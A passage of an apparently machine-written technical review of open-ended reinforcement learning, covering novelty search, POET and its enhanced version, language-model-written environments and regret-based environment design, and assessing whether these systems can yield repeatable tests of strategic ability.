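# Open-Ended Reinforcement Learning as a Source of Adversarial Tests

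## What open-ended learning is and what a strategic measure needs

In open-ended reinforcement learning, researchers build a system that keeps generating new problems for an agent to learn from, such as terrain to cross, games to play or opponents to beat. Most built these systems to improve training. Because the problems are unfamiliar and don't run out, they also look like a source of tests, including tests of strategic ability, meaning how well an agent does against others who pursue their own goals. Whether the systems deliver such tests is a separate question from whether they train good agents.

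### Agents, environments and rewards

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error in an environment, a simulated world with its own rules and rewards, such as a maze or a card game. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a textbook, describes the cycle that most algorithms share, in which the agent observes the state of the world, takes an action, and then observes the next state and a reward, a number that indicates how well it is doing. Nobody shows the agent the correct action, so it has to learn from the rewards which actions lead to higher rewards, sometimes many steps later.

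An agent's policy, usually written π, is the rule by which it chooses its actions. An agent that sees everything can choose from the current state alone, but one that plays cards cannot see its opponent's hand, so it acts on an internal state z, a memory that it updates with each observation. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, writes the action at time t as π(z), where z is the internal state at that time. In most recent systems the policy is a neural network, and training adjusts the network to increase the expected total reward.

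One environment can contain many levels, which are specific instances such as a particular maze. An agent that practises on a single maze may memorise it. Experimenters therefore hold out some levels from training and use the agent's score on them to check whether it learned to solve mazes in general or only the ones it trained on. Some levels also contain co-players, other agents who may be rivals or partners. The best action then depends on what those agents are about to do.

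Ordinary reinforcement learning assumes that the experimenter knows which tasks matter. In open-ended reinforcement learning, according to *Open-ended Multi-agent Autocurricula via Visual Inspection of Policies with Multi-modal LLMs* (2026), the experimenter knows only the set of possible tasks, and how often each will come up is either unknown or undefined. The agent has no final objective and must cope with whatever the set contains. A common method is the automatic curriculum, in which an algorithm, without a teacher, chooses a sequence of training tasks that each prepare the agent for later ones, before the agent moves on to other tasks.

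### From artificial life to novelty search

Open-endedness comes from artificial life, a field whose researchers fill simulated worlds with creatures that must survive and reproduce, then watch what evolves. The makers of well-known worlds such as Thomas Ray's Tierra, Avida, PolyWorld and Alastair Channon's Geb set no problem to solve. They hoped for an explosion of complexity like the one on Earth, and in 1992 Mark Bedau proposed a set of measurements, the activity statistics, to tell whether one was under way. Geb passed the strictest grade of that test. Yet Stanley, Lehman and Soros (2017) recall in *Open-endedness* that anyone watching these worlds saw creatures learn to chase each other or grow faster, and little else of interest. The field therefore learned early that a system can pass a formal test without having the quality the test was meant to measure.

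Lehman and Stanley (2008), in *Exploiting Open-Endedness to Solve Problems Through the Search for Novelty*, cut the idea loose from simulated ecologies. If the interesting thing about evolution is that it keeps producing new forms, they reasoned, then a program can look for new forms directly. Their algorithm, novelty search, breeds a population of small neural networks and favours those whose behaviour differs most from what has come before. It scores a network x by the average distance between its behaviour and the k most similar behaviours in the current population and in an archive of past discoveries:

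ρ(x) = (1/k) · Σ dist(x, μᵢ)

Here μᵢ is the i-th nearest neighbour, and k was 15 in the experiments. A high ρ means that few networks have behaved like x. The score does not depend on progress towards a goal.

Lehman and Stanley tested novelty search on a simulated robot in a maze whose dead ends run close to the goal. A conventional evolutionary search rewarded robots for finishing near the goal, which drove them into the dead ends. Novelty search rewarded a robot for finishing where no robot had finished before. On the harder of two mazes, novelty search found a robot that reached the goal in 39 of 40 runs, against three of 40 for the goal-seeking search and four of 40 for a search that picked parents at random. The result depends on describing a robot's behaviour by where it finished. A maze has only so many places to finish, so a search that must keep finding new ones is likely to come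 across the goal. Lehman and Stanley acknowledged that the measure of novelty has to fit the domain, and that nothing in the method favours refining a solution once it has found one.

Nine years later, the essay by Stanley and colleagues set a harder target. They described evolution on Earth as a "never-ending algorithm", a single process that invented all of nature in one run, and conceded that novelty search falls short of this. It stops producing anything interesting within days, because a maze or a walking robot allows only so many interesting behaviours and novelty search cannot add new problems. In nature, for example, trees were one solution to the problem of survival, and they created a new way to survive, which giraffes later took up. A fully open-ended process has to generate new problems along with new solutions. The essay pointed to a first attempt, minimal criterion coevolution,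 in which mazes and maze-solvers evolve side by side.

### Why researchers wanted problems without end

Machine learning has mostly advanced from one fixed challenge to the next. *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2019) gives three examples. ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, appeared in 2009, and by 2015 neural networks were beating people at classifying them. Atari video games became a test in 2013, and learning programs soon overtook human players on many of them. Then AlphaGo and its successors beat the best professionals at Go. *Enhanced POET* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2020) points out that once an algorithm has solved a task, running it longer in that domain gains nothing, and a person has to think of the next challenge.

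The other reason is that the first steps toward a hard skill may not look like progress. *Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) compares this to a finger trap, a woven tube that tightens when one pulls. Escaping starts with pushing the fingers together, so a score for "closeness to freedom" would penalize the correct first move. Similarly, a two-legged robot that is learning to walk falls on every attempt at first, and the score does not reflect improvements in its leg movements unless somebody first hangs the robot from a string. Trainers can arrange such stepping stones into a curriculum by hand only if they know what the stones are, and for an ambitious goal nobody does. A process that creates many problems in parallel and tries the solution to one on the others does not require this knowledge.

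This argument shows less than its proponents hoped. It gives good reason to distrust hand-picked steps, but we need experiments to determine whether a generator will find the right ones with a practical amount of resources.

Tests also become less useful over time, for partly different reasons. In *GENSTRAT*, Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues (2026) observe that fixed collections of games for testing language models saturate as the models improve. Well-known games also appear in the models' training text, so a model that seems to reason its way to good play may be remembering it. Their remedy is procedural generation, in which an algorithm makes levels or games using random choices instead of a person making them by hand. An endless supply of games helps here because a model is unlikely to have memorised a new game. The POET researchers wanted a different benefit, and a system can easily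 provide one without the other.

### Novel and learnable

For years the field had no agreed definition of open-endedness. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, proposed one that has become a common point of reference. A system produces a sequence of artifacts, which may be policies, levels or aircraft designs. An observer watches the sequence and, having seen everything up to time t, predicts the artifact that will appear at a later time T. Write ℓ(t, T) for the error of that prediction and E for the average over chance. The system is open-ended for this observer if the sequence has two properties:

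- Novelty. For every t and every later T there is a still later T′ with E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)]. However much the observer has seen, something harder to predict lies ahead.
- Learnability. For any T, and any two earlier times t < t′, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)]. Seeing more of the past always makes a given future artifact easier to predict.

A television that shows random static fails on novelty, because the observer soon learns the statistics of the noise and then sees nothing new. A television that keeps switching to unrelated channels surprises the observer every time, but it fails on learnability because past channels don't help the observer predict the next one.

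Whether a system is open-ended depends largely on the observer and the time span. A system that designs aircraft is open-ended for a student of aerospace engineering, but not for a mouse, which can learn nothing from the designs, or for an alien who knows so much about flight that none of them are new. Hughes and colleagues count AlphaGo's successive policies as open-ended for human players, though only within Go. They put the limit for AdA, an agent trained in a large space of generated 3D tasks, at about a month of training, after which novelty levelled off. They say POET will stall once its agents can cross every terrain its generator can produce.

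Zhu and Van Roy (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning*, object that an agent could produce new and learnable policies forever without gaining information that raises its reward. They propose to count useful information instead. Their setting is the bandit, a problem in which an agent repeatedly picks an action, as if choosing among slot machines, and receives a noisy reward that depends on unknown facts θ. The bit-equivalent of a reward level is the least information about θ that an agent needs, on average, to choose actions that earn that much. An environment is open-ended if some agent can make the average bit-equivalent of its rewards grow in proportion to time.

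Few familiar cases qualify. With ten slot machines, identifying the best one takes at most log 10, or about 2.3 nats of information, and then nothing useful is left to learn. Even infinitely many machines don't qualify if their payoffs are unrelated, because the average then grows no faster than the logarithm of time. Zhu and Van Roy construct a bandit that does qualify, with an endless row of switches whose hidden values are drawn from a normal distribution centred on −1. The agent may turn on any finite number of switches and collect the sum of their values. Only about one switch in six is worth turning on, so the agent must always learn more to earn more.

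Their definition fills a gap, but it covers only a single agent interacting with a machine, while the definition by Hughes and colleagues covers a sequence and its observer. Neither requires rivals, so a process can be open-ended in both senses without showing which of two agents would win a negotiation.

### What a strategic measure needs

Adding other agents to an environment does not by itself make it a test of strategy. In *Definition and properties to assess multi-agent environments as social intelligence tests*, Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo (2014) make this point about social intelligence, which they define as expected performance across a set of multi-agent environments. If the other agents' actions don't affect an agent's rewards, their presence is irrelevant to its score. If their actions do matter, the score depends heavily on which agents they are. Lions predict the movements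 of zebras well and may do worse with other prey, so a measure of hunting ability has to specify the prey. Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo include reliability and validity among the properties a practical test should have.

A strategic measure is a score of how well an agent does against others who pursue their own goals, and it has to meet four requirements. The tournament by Shadarevian and colleagues, in which twelve language models played 50 generated card games against one another, illustrates each requirement.

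1. It can score agents that did not train in the environment. In the tournament every model receives the rulebook of a new game and, at each turn, a list of legal moves, so any model that reads text can enter. Compare the robots in the 2008 maze. An outsider would need the same ten sensors and two motors even to take part, and Lehman and Stanley scored only networks that had evolved in that maze.

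2. Its ranking is repeatable. Shadarevian and colleagues had each pair of models play every deal twice, with the seats swapped, and then checked how far the ranking depended on the choice of games. When they refitted it on random sets of only 12 games, the typical rank correlation with the full ranking was 0.94, where 1 means an identical order. Counting wins instead of chips changed the order more (a correlation of 0.77), so the ranking is stable for one way of keeping score and looser across two.

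3. It includes opponents who adapt to the agent. The card tournament does not. Every match is a single deal, and no model remembers earlier deals or knows whom it is facing. A side experiment indicates what is missing: models that could read the strategy of a fixed computer opponent gained about 0.7 chips per game, in a tournament where roughly three chips separated the best model from the worst. Opponents in the world do study each other. Human Go players, according to Hughes and colleagues, can improve their results against AlphaGo by learning from its play.

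4. Its scores predict results in strategic situations outside the test. The tournament ranking predicted how the models did on freshly generated games and on six games of other kinds, among them a board game, a market and a negotiation, and it did so better than a ranking of general ability. The evidence is good as far as it reaches, but the same software engine produced the six new games, and a negotiation between strangers over something of value is a good deal further away.

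A curriculum only has to keep the agent learning, so it needs none of these things. Its levels can suit a single learner, never repeat, and have no relation to anything outside the simulator. Novelty search, for example, produced robots that solved the maze, even though its score is useless for ranking robots because it rates one stuck in an unvisited corner as highly as one at the goal. Training and measurement can even conflict. The more closely a curriculum follows one agent's progress, the less comparable two agents' scores on it are, because each agent has faced different problems.

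The requirement about adapting opponents rests on a distinction between procedural and adversarial novelty. Procedural novelty comes from a generator that produces new problems without aiming at the tested agent's weaknesses. Adversarial novelty comes from an opponent or search process that adapts to beat that particular agent. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (Samvelyan, 2025) presents an example of each. MiniHack, a toolkit for building randomised levels from the dungeon game NetHack, provides procedural novelty. MADRID provides adversarial novelty by taking an already trained football-playing agent, altering match situations step by step, and keeping those in which the agent falls furthest short of what was possible.

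## POET: generating obstacle courses together with agents that solve them

POET, the Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer, was an attempt to build what Stanley and colleagues had asked for, a process that invents new problems while it solves old ones. Wang and colleagues based its design on minimal criterion coevolution, a method Brant and Stanley introduced in 2017 that evolves mazes alongside the neural networks that solve them. A network may reproduce if it solves at least one maze, and a maze may reproduce if at least one network solves it. Over a run, the mazes become more complicated and the networks evolve to solve them.

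Wang and colleagues saw two limits in this scheme. Once a network solves a maze, nothing pushes it to solve that maze better. The method also keeps a new maze only if some network can already solve it, so it discards mazes that are slightly too hard, even if a network could learn to solve them. Difficulty can therefore rise only by drift. POET gives every problem its own agent, which keeps practising on it, and accepts a new problem if an existing agent already does moderately well on it.

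### The loop

The agent is a simulated two-legged walker that has to cross a strip of ground within a time limit. Motors drive its hips and knees, ten rangefinders sense the terrain, and 14 other readings report its posture and movement. Its policy is a small neural network with 24 inputs, two hidden layers of 40 units and four outputs. At each time step the walker earns

130 × (distance moved forward) − 5 × (change in body angle) − 0.00035 × (motor torque)

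and a fall costs 100 points and ends the attempt. A walker solves a course when it reaches the far end with a score of at least 230, which takes reasonably efficient walking.

The walking simulator is the environment and each obstacle course is a level, although Wang and colleagues call each course an environment. A short list of numbers describes a course: ranges for stump height, gap width and step height, the number of steps, and the roughness of the ground. A stored random seed fixes the exact layout, so anyone can rebuild the course later.

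A run starts with one flat course and one walker with random weights. POET then cycles through these operations:

1. It finds the walkers that score at least 200 on their own courses and copies those courses with small random changes, such as taller stumps or wider gaps. It makes 512 such children, and each child inherits a copy of its parent's walker.
2. It keeps a child only if the inherited walker scores between 50 and 300 on it. A lower score suggests a course too hard to learn from, and a higher one suggests a course with little left to teach.
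3. It ranks the remaining children by novelty, scored as in novelty search but on the courses' lists of numbers and with the five nearest courses, past or present.
4. It tries all the current walkers on the highest-ranked children, gives each child the walker that does best, and applies the limits of 50 and 300 again, because a course that troubles one walker may be trivial for another. When the population passes its cap of 20 courses, the oldest ones leave.
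5. It trains every walker on its own course.
6. At intervals it tries every walker on every other course, both as it is and after one training step there. If a visitor beats the resident, a copy of the visitor takes the resident's place.

The published account describes the third step inconsistently. The pseudocode ranks children by novelty, but in the description of the experiment, POET admits the lowest-scoring children first when too many pass the filter. These rules favour different courses, so it is hard to tell how much of the variety in the results came from selecting for novelty.

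For training, Wang and colleagues used an evolution strategy. It adds random noise to a walker's weights θ to make 512 variants, scores each variant on the course, and shifts the weights towards the variants that did well:

θ ← θ + α · (1 / nσ) · Σ E(θ + σεᵢ) εᵢ

Here εᵢ is the random noise in variant i, σ is the size of that noise, E is the score on the course, n is 512 and α sets the step size. Any reinforcement learning algorithm could replace this update rule. Wang and colleagues made three runs of up to 25,200 iterations, each lasting about ten days on 256 processor cores.

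### Comparisons with simpler training

No two runs of POET produce the same courses, so Wang and colleagues had no standard benchmark for it. They instead tested whether simpler methods could solve courses that POET had generated and solved.

They first tried direct optimisation, training five new walkers on each of three courses with the same evolution strategy for up to 16,000 steps. One course had wide gaps, one had rough ground and one had high stumps. The best scores were 17.9 on the gaps, 39.6 on the rough ground and 13.6 on the stumps, far short of the 230 needed. The walkers had learned to advance to the first serious obstacle and stop. One lowered a foot into the gap and balanced there until time ran out. Standing still avoids the 100-point penalty for falling, so the optimiser converges on it. The same optimiser had earlier coped with the simulator's standard obstacle course, which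 has similar but much easier obstacles.

A hand-built curriculum is a harder baseline for POET to beat. In the direct-path version, a walker starts on flat ground and moves through a sequence of courses whose obstacles grow in small steps until they match the target. It moves on whenever it scores 200, the score at which POET lets a course reproduce. Wang and colleagues sorted the targets by how many of three conditions they met: stumps up to at least 2.4 units high, gaps up to at least 6 units wide, and roughness of at least 4.5. These thresholds are 1.2, 2 and 4.5 times the values in the standard course. The curriculum often solved targets that met one condition but failed on those that met two or three. The harder the target, the further from it the walker got stuck.

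This is good evidence that POET can reach courses that a direct curriculum does not. It is weaker evidence that POET is better at solving a course chosen by someone else, because every target was one POET had already solved. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that POET cannot guarantee reaching a target fixed in advance. Each curriculum run also got only as many training steps as POET had used along the target's line of ancestors, accounting for transfers, while POET could receive useful walkers from a whole population of other courses.

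Those arrivals were essential. In one run, a walker on flat ground had learned to shuffle along in a crouch. At iteration 400 its course produced a child with small stumps, and the child's copy of the walker kept tripping until it learned to stand up and jump. At iteration 1,175 POET copied the upright walker back to the flat course, where it went on to score 349. With the same amount of training but no transfer, the crouching walker reached 309. When Wang and colleagues switched off all transfers, POET solved no course that met all three conditions.

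The number of transfers is less informative. Each run made about 19,000 attempts to replace a resident walker, and roughly half succeeded. In the follow-up paper on Enhanced POET, Wang and colleagues concluded that many of these replacements were false positives caused by noisy scores. They changed the rule so that an incoming walker had to beat the best of the resident's last five scores, both before and after a training step. The replacement rate fell to about 22 percent, and POET created and solved equally hard and varied courses using about 80 percent as much computation.

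### A course is new if it ranks the walkers differently

The 2019 version measured novelty by comparing course features such as stump height and gap width. Using POET in another domain would require designing a new list of features, and two courses can differ on such a list without being different problems for a walker. Enhanced POET replaces the list with PATA-EC, short for "performance of all transferred agents environment characterization", which describes a course entirely by how the agents do on it. POET runs all current and archived walkers on the course, clips their scores at a lower and an upper limit, and replaces the scores with ranks spaced evenly from 0.5 to −0.5. The distance between two courses is the Euclidean distance between their lists of ranks.

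Suppose there are five walkers, and every score lies within the limits:

| Walker | Old course: score | Rank | Harder course: score | Rank | Reversed course: score | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 220 | 0.5 | 150 | 0.5 | 60 | −0.5 |
| B | 180 | 0.25 | 120 | 0.25 | 100 | −0.25 |
| C | 140 | 0 | 95 | 0 | 140 | 0 |
| D | 100 | −0.25 | 70 | −0.25 | 180 | 0.25 |
| E | 60 | −0.5 | 55 | −0.5 | 220 | 0.5 |

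Every walker does worse on the harder course, but their order stays the same, so the course's distance from the old one is 0 and PATA-EC does not count it as new. On the reversed course the ranks differ by 1, 0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1, so the distance is √(1 + 0.25 + 0 + 0.25 + 1) = √2.5, or about 1.58, the largest possible with five walkers. In an intermediate case from Wang and colleagues, a walker that keeps one leg raised comes last on flat ground because it wastes energy, but first on a course with high stumps because the raised leg clears them. If the other four keep their order and each drop one place, the distance is about 1.12.

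Wang and colleagues credit the principle that a useful new challenge makes new distinctions among agents to de Jong and Pollack's *Ideal Evaluation from Coevolution* (2004). The principle applies to testing as much as to training. If ten courses all rank the walkers in the same order, an examiner learns little more about that order from all ten than from one. A course that ranks the walkers differently reveals a skill that the others didn't test.

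This is a drawback for a strategic measure. The more the courses differ in how they rank walkers, the more an overall ranking depends on the choice and weighting of courses, and POET has no rule for either. The distinctions also depend on the walkers in a particular run, so a course on which they all tie could still separate two walkers from elsewhere.

In this simulator, POET needed about 82 percent more computation with PATA-EC, the general measure, than with the hand-made features to reach the same variety and difficulty. But PATA-EC allowed Wang and colleagues to drop the fixed set of stumps and gaps. In Enhanced POET, a small neural network called a compositional pattern-producing network generates the course. It takes a horizontal position as input and returns the height of the ground there. Mutations add nodes and connections to the network, so the landscapes begin flat or sloping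 and can become arbitrarily complex. There is no obvious list of features for measuring how different two such landscapes are, but PATA-EC needs only the walkers' scores.

### Counting what a run invents

To compare the two versions, Wang and colleagues introduced ANNECS, the accumulated number of novel environments created and solved. A course counts if it is neither too easy nor too hard when tested on all the walkers the run has produced so far, including archived ones, and if a walker in the run eventually solves it. This excludes courses that the walkers can already handle and courses that are impossible.

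In the median of five runs, the count for the original POET flattened after about 20,000 iterations, while the count for Enhanced POET kept rising through all 60,000. Its growth slowed slightly after 30,000. Wang and colleagues attribute this to agents needing more practice on harder courses before those courses can reproduce, but they did not publish the data behind that explanation. They attribute the original version's plateau to its limited supply of obstacle types. This is plausible, but the two versions differ in their novelty measure, their transfer rule and how they draw courses, so the comparison cannot separate the effects of these changes.

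The controls for Enhanced POET were also stronger than those for the original. Wang and colleagues picked 15 courses from the early, middle and late stages of five runs and gave two learning algorithms, the evolution strategy and the widely used PPO (proximal policy optimization), the same budget that POET had used. Each algorithm trained either directly on the target course or through a curriculum that raised the ground from flat to its full height in steps of 2 percent. Direct training solved early courses but no late ones, and the curriculum also did much worse than POET on the late ones.

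ANNECS measures how inventive a whole run is, so it cannot rank two walkers, and it depends on score limits that researchers set for this simulator. The walkers were specialists. Wang and colleagues tested the first 80 walkers of a run on the first 80 courses. Most did badly on courses created much later than their own, as expected, but they also had limited success on earlier ones. No walker could solve most of the courses.

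The scores on individual courses come closer to measuring the agent, but they meet only the first of the four requirements for a strategic measure, and only for controllers built for this body, with its 24 readings and four motors. The rebuilt courses could in principle give a repeatable ranking, but Wang and colleagues did not rank outside walkers on a fixed set of courses. The scores cannot meet the other two requirements because a course contains no co-player. The ground does not respond to the walker, and POET changes it at random. The filter selects courses of middling difficulty and does not search for courses that would defeat a given walker, so the novelty is procedural.

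### Environments written as code by language models

The walking simulator limits what POET can invent, and several groups have tried to get past that limit by having a language model write the problems. The survey *Co-Evolution in Agentic Systems* (2026) groups POET with these newer systems as ways of constructing executable worlds. *LLM-POET* (Aki, Ikeda and colleagues, 2024) stays closest to the original. It keeps the POET loop but replaces the pattern-producing network with a language model trained on text descriptions of soft-robot courses. Agents gained 34 percent more from coevolution than they did with the older generator.

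A larger space of possible problems makes it harder to choose among them. Endlessly many tasks can be learnable but not worth learning, such as kicking a ball into a goal from slightly different positions. *OMNI* (2023) proposed letting a language model choose, on the grounds that it has learned from its training text what people find interesting. This worked better than picking tasks at random or by how fast the agent was improving on them.

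*OMNI-EPIC* (Faldor, Cully and colleagues, 2024) extended this from choosing tasks to writing them. The system keeps an archive of tasks that its agents have learned or failed. A language model reads a few related entries, describes a new task in words, and then turns the description into Python code for a physics simulator, with the objects, the reward, the stopping rule and a function that checks for success. The model also compares the task with similar ones, and the system discards it if it isn't interestingly different. A reinforcement learning agent, a simulated robot with six actions, then trains on the task, starting from the policy that solved the most similar earlier one. If the agent fails, the language model may simplify the task or change the reward. For example, after a robot failed to push a box onto a moving platform, later tasks with platforms left out the pushing.

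Faldor and colleagues mainly measured the variety of the tasks. They converted each task to a point on a two-dimensional map and counted how many cells the tasks filled, in runs where no agent trained and the system assumed that every task was solvable. In five shorter runs with training, they used ANNECS-OMNI, which is ANNECS with the extra condition that a language model rates the task as interesting compared with those already solved. The full system beat versions without the archive or without the interest filter on both measures. The ANNECS-OMNI result is less impressive than it sounds, because a language model's ratings of interest both guide the full system and help to score it, which puts the version without the filter at a disadvantage.

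There is also some doubt about whether the automatic check correctly identifies solved tasks, because it agreed with human judgements 72.7 percent of the time in a study with 50 participants. Each agent is a specialist, as in POET, and Faldor and colleagues give no evidence that their agents generalise across tasks. The system's scores therefore meet none of the four requirements.

Mitsides, Faldor and Cully (2026), in *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds*, trained one general agent and tested it on levels from outside the generator. They used Craftax, a survival game in which a player gathers materials, makes tools and descends through dungeons. An open-weights language model writes variants of the game that change the terrain, starting equipment or combat rules. It builds on levels that the agent sometimes solves, scored by p(1 − p), where p is the success rate,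 so a level solved half the time scores highest. Early levels might include a ready-made workshop that is missing from later ones.

After two billion steps of training, the agent averaged 48.55 on 1,024 held-out Craftax worlds, against 41.59 for the best rival method. It made iron armour in 47 percent of attempts, compared with 15 percent, and defeated gnome warriors in 15 percent, which the rivals never did. When Mitsides and colleagues withheld the agent's results and the parent level from the language model, the average fell to 41.12, so the benefit came from fitting the levels to the learner. The held-out score meets the first requirement for any agent that can play Craftax, and it looks repeatable, with eight training runs per method and standard errors of about half a point. But this is a property of Craftax, which other researchers built. The generated levels were used only for training,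 and no opponent in the test worlds studies the player.

*SimWorld Studio* (2026) follows the same pattern in three dimensions. A coding agent builds streets and mazes in a commercial game engine, checks them for collisions and blocked routes, and adjusts their difficulty to suit an agent learning to navigate. Training in these adaptive worlds gave the navigator a success rate 18 percentage points higher than training in fixed worlds, and 40 points higher than no training.

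Fitting problems to one learner has a drawback, according to Fan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Environment Evolution for Terminal Agents*. Their agents are language models that work through a computer's command line. If a generator builds new tasks around one model's failures, it learns about that model's blind spots and may run dry as the failures become rare. Fan and colleagues try to separate the difficulty of a task from the weakness of a model. They divide a task into steps, each with a scenario σ that the agent meets and a skill κ that it has to apply, and define difficulty as

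D = Σ [ −log p(σ) − log p(κ | σ) ]

where the sum runs over the steps and p is how common the scenario or skill is in the world at large, as a web-searching agent estimates it. A task gets harder if it has more steps, rarer scenarios or rarer skills. A model's weakness at a step is the amount by which the same expression, computed with the model's own probabilities, exceeds the general one. If one agent in ten would think of the right skill but the model does so one time in a hundred, the excess is log 10, or about 2.3.

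The system rewrote each of 500 starting tasks over as many as 15 generations, and Fan and colleagues checked the difficulty by having three strong models attempt the tasks eight times each. Under the two stronger settings for rewriting, the pass rates of all three models fell to zero. This confirms that the tasks became harder for models that had no part in shaping them, but once every model fails, the pass rate cannot show whether further rewriting adds difficulty or which model is better. Training on the tasks raised the scores of two open-weight models by 14.4 and 18.0 percentage points on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a separate benchmark of command-line work. As with Craftax, the usable measure came from outside the generator, and Terminal-Bench has no opponents.

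*AutoEnv* (2025) is an exception because its purpose is measurement. Its coding agents write environments with varied rules to test how well agents learn across them. Each environment has to run, generate valid levels and pass a reliability check that compares different models. The POET line of work has no equivalent reliability check, which is directly relevant to whether a ranking is repeatable.

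*COvolve* (Sygkounas, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to having an opponent. One language model writes both the levels and the policies that play them, as Python programs. The levels are mazes with locked doors, obstacle fields and city streets. After each round, the system runs every policy on every level and finds the mixture of policies with the best worst-case result across the levels. It then drafts several new levels and keeps the one on which that mixture does worst. This is adversarial novelty, but the designer does not act during play, and even the reckless drivers on its streets are part of the level's code. Choosing the level with the lowest score could also fill the archive with impossible levels, so Sygkounas and colleagues restrict the designer to building blocks that keep levels solvable. They suggest selecting by regret as a more principled remedy.

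The mixture still did well on old levels where the latest policy alone had got worse. Its advantage was smaller on standard benchmarks. Both scored perfectly on three mazes, and in an unfamiliar town the mixture averaged 0.71 against 0.62 for the latest policy. Sygkounas and colleagues did not average the archive results across runs, because each run produced its own set of levels.

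## Environment designers trained to find an agent's weaknesses

POET changes its courses at random and uses fixed score limits to discard the unsuitable ones. Another approach directs the designer to look for levels that expose what the agent cannot yet do. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) named the problem unsupervised environment design. A developer supplies an environment with some features left open, such as the positions of the walls in a maze, and an algorithm called the teacher fills them in. Each choice, written θ, makes one level. The agent in training, called the student, practises on these levels while the teacher adjusts its choices to the student's progress. Developers hope the student will then cope with levels it has not practised on.

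### Rewarding the teacher

The simplest teacher draws levels at random, without regard to the student. This method, called domain randomisation, is widely used in robotics. In a maze task, randomly placed blocks seldom line up into corridors, so the student rarely trains on anything like a real maze.

If a teacher is rewarded whenever the student fails, its surest strategy is to wall off the goal, but the student learns nothing from a maze without a solution. To avoid this, Dennis and colleagues developed PAIRED (Protagonist Antagonist Induced Regret Environment Design), which adds a second agent, the antagonist, to attempt the same levels. The teacher's reward is the antagonist's score minus the student's.

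Suppose that a teacher can choose among three mazes, and that scores run from 0 for never reaching the goal to 1 for reaching it quickly:

| Maze | Antagonist's score | Student's score | Reward for causing failure (minus the student's score) | Reward for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 1.0 | 1.0 | −1.0 | 0 |
| Impossible | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Learnable | 0.9 | 0.3 | −0.3 | 0.6 |

A teacher rewarded when the agent fails picks the impossible maze, where its reward is highest. A teacher rewarded for the gap between the antagonist's performance and the agent's gets no reward for that maze, because the antagonist fails there too, so it picks the learnable one.

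The gap between the antagonist's score and the student's estimates the student's regret, which is the difference between the best achievable score on a level and the score the student gets. The gap tends to be largest on the easiest level that the student fails. If agents score more for finishing sooner, the antagonist scores higher on a short maze than on a long one, so the gap is larger when the student fails a short maze. Once the student masters short mazes, the teacher has to find harder ones.

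Dennis and colleagues compared the failure-seeking teacher with the PAIRED teacher in a simulation of a hopping robot, where the teacher pushes on the robot's joints at every time step. They capped the pushes at a tenth of the robot's own strength, raised the cap to full strength over 300 rounds of training, and then left the teacher unconstrained. The failure-seeking teacher drove the robot's score to zero for the rest of training, while the PAIRED teacher kept the task feasible without any tuning.

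### The minimax-regret guarantee

One round of PAIRED has four steps:

1. The teacher, a neural network, builds a maze by placing the agent, then the goal, then one block at a time.
2. The student and the antagonist each attempt the maze several times.
3. The algorithm estimates regret as the antagonist's best score minus the student's average score.
4. Reinforcement learning updates all three networks, the student to shrink the gap and the other two to widen it.

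Write U(π, θ) for the expected score of policy π on level θ. The regret of π on that level is

Regret(π, θ) = max over π* of U(π*, θ) − U(π, θ)

and a minimax-regret policy is one whose largest regret over all levels is as small as possible. Dennis and colleagues proved that the student has such a policy if two conditions hold. The three networks must be in a Nash equilibrium, meaning that none can gain by changing its policy alone, and the teacher and antagonist together must be playing a best response to the student. Under these conditions the teacher and antagonist act as one player whose gain is exactly the student's loss. The game is then an ordinary two-player zero-sum game, for which the result is classical.

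Their other theorem gives conditions under which a minimax-regret policy succeeds on every level where success is possible. The theorem assumes that every outcome is clearly a success or a failure, that the distance C between the worst success and the best failure is greater than the spread of scores within either group, and that a single policy can succeed on all of those levels. For example, let failures score 0 and successes between 0.9 and 1, so that C is 0.9. A policy that succeeds on every solvable level never has a regret above 0.1, while a policy that fails one solvable level has a regret of at least 0.9 there. Minimising the largest regret therefore rules out the failing policy.

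A rule that maximises the worst score can select a different policy from minimax regret. Say policy A scores 0 on both of two levels, and policy B scores 100 on one and −1 on the other. The worst-score rule selects A, because its worst score is 0 and B's is −1. Minimax regret selects B, because its largest regret is 1 and A's is 100.

Training several networks against one another may never reach an equilibrium. In a maze where the agent sees only its surroundings, two levels can look identical but require opposite turns, so there may be no policy that always succeeds. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) found that once the student reaches the smallest possible worst-case regret, the teacher keeps choosing levels on which regret cannot fall any further. Learning then stalls, even if the student could still improve on other levels.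 The paper proposed a stricter objective and an algorithm, ReMiDi, that kept learning where training with ordinary minimax regret stopped.

Dennis and colleagues tested the students on mazes that none had trained on. PAIRED's students did best but still failed most of the time, solving a human-designed labyrinth in 40 percent of attempts and a second large maze in 18 percent. Students of the failure-seeking teacher solved them in 10 and 0 percent of attempts, and students trained with domain randomisation never solved either. The comparison with POET is less informative because the stand-in for POET, a population of failure-seeking teachers, lacked POET's filter for difficulty.

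### Replaying and editing difficult levels

Training a teacher network is hard because it makes dozens of choices to build a maze and gets a single reward at the end. Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2021) showed in *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* that a teacher does not need to learn to build levels. They adapted prioritised level replay (PLR), which generates levels at random, scores each by how much the student could still improve on it, and keeps the highest-scoring ones in a buffer. In each episode, it either tries a new random level or replays one from the buffer, favouring those with high scores and those it has not used recently.

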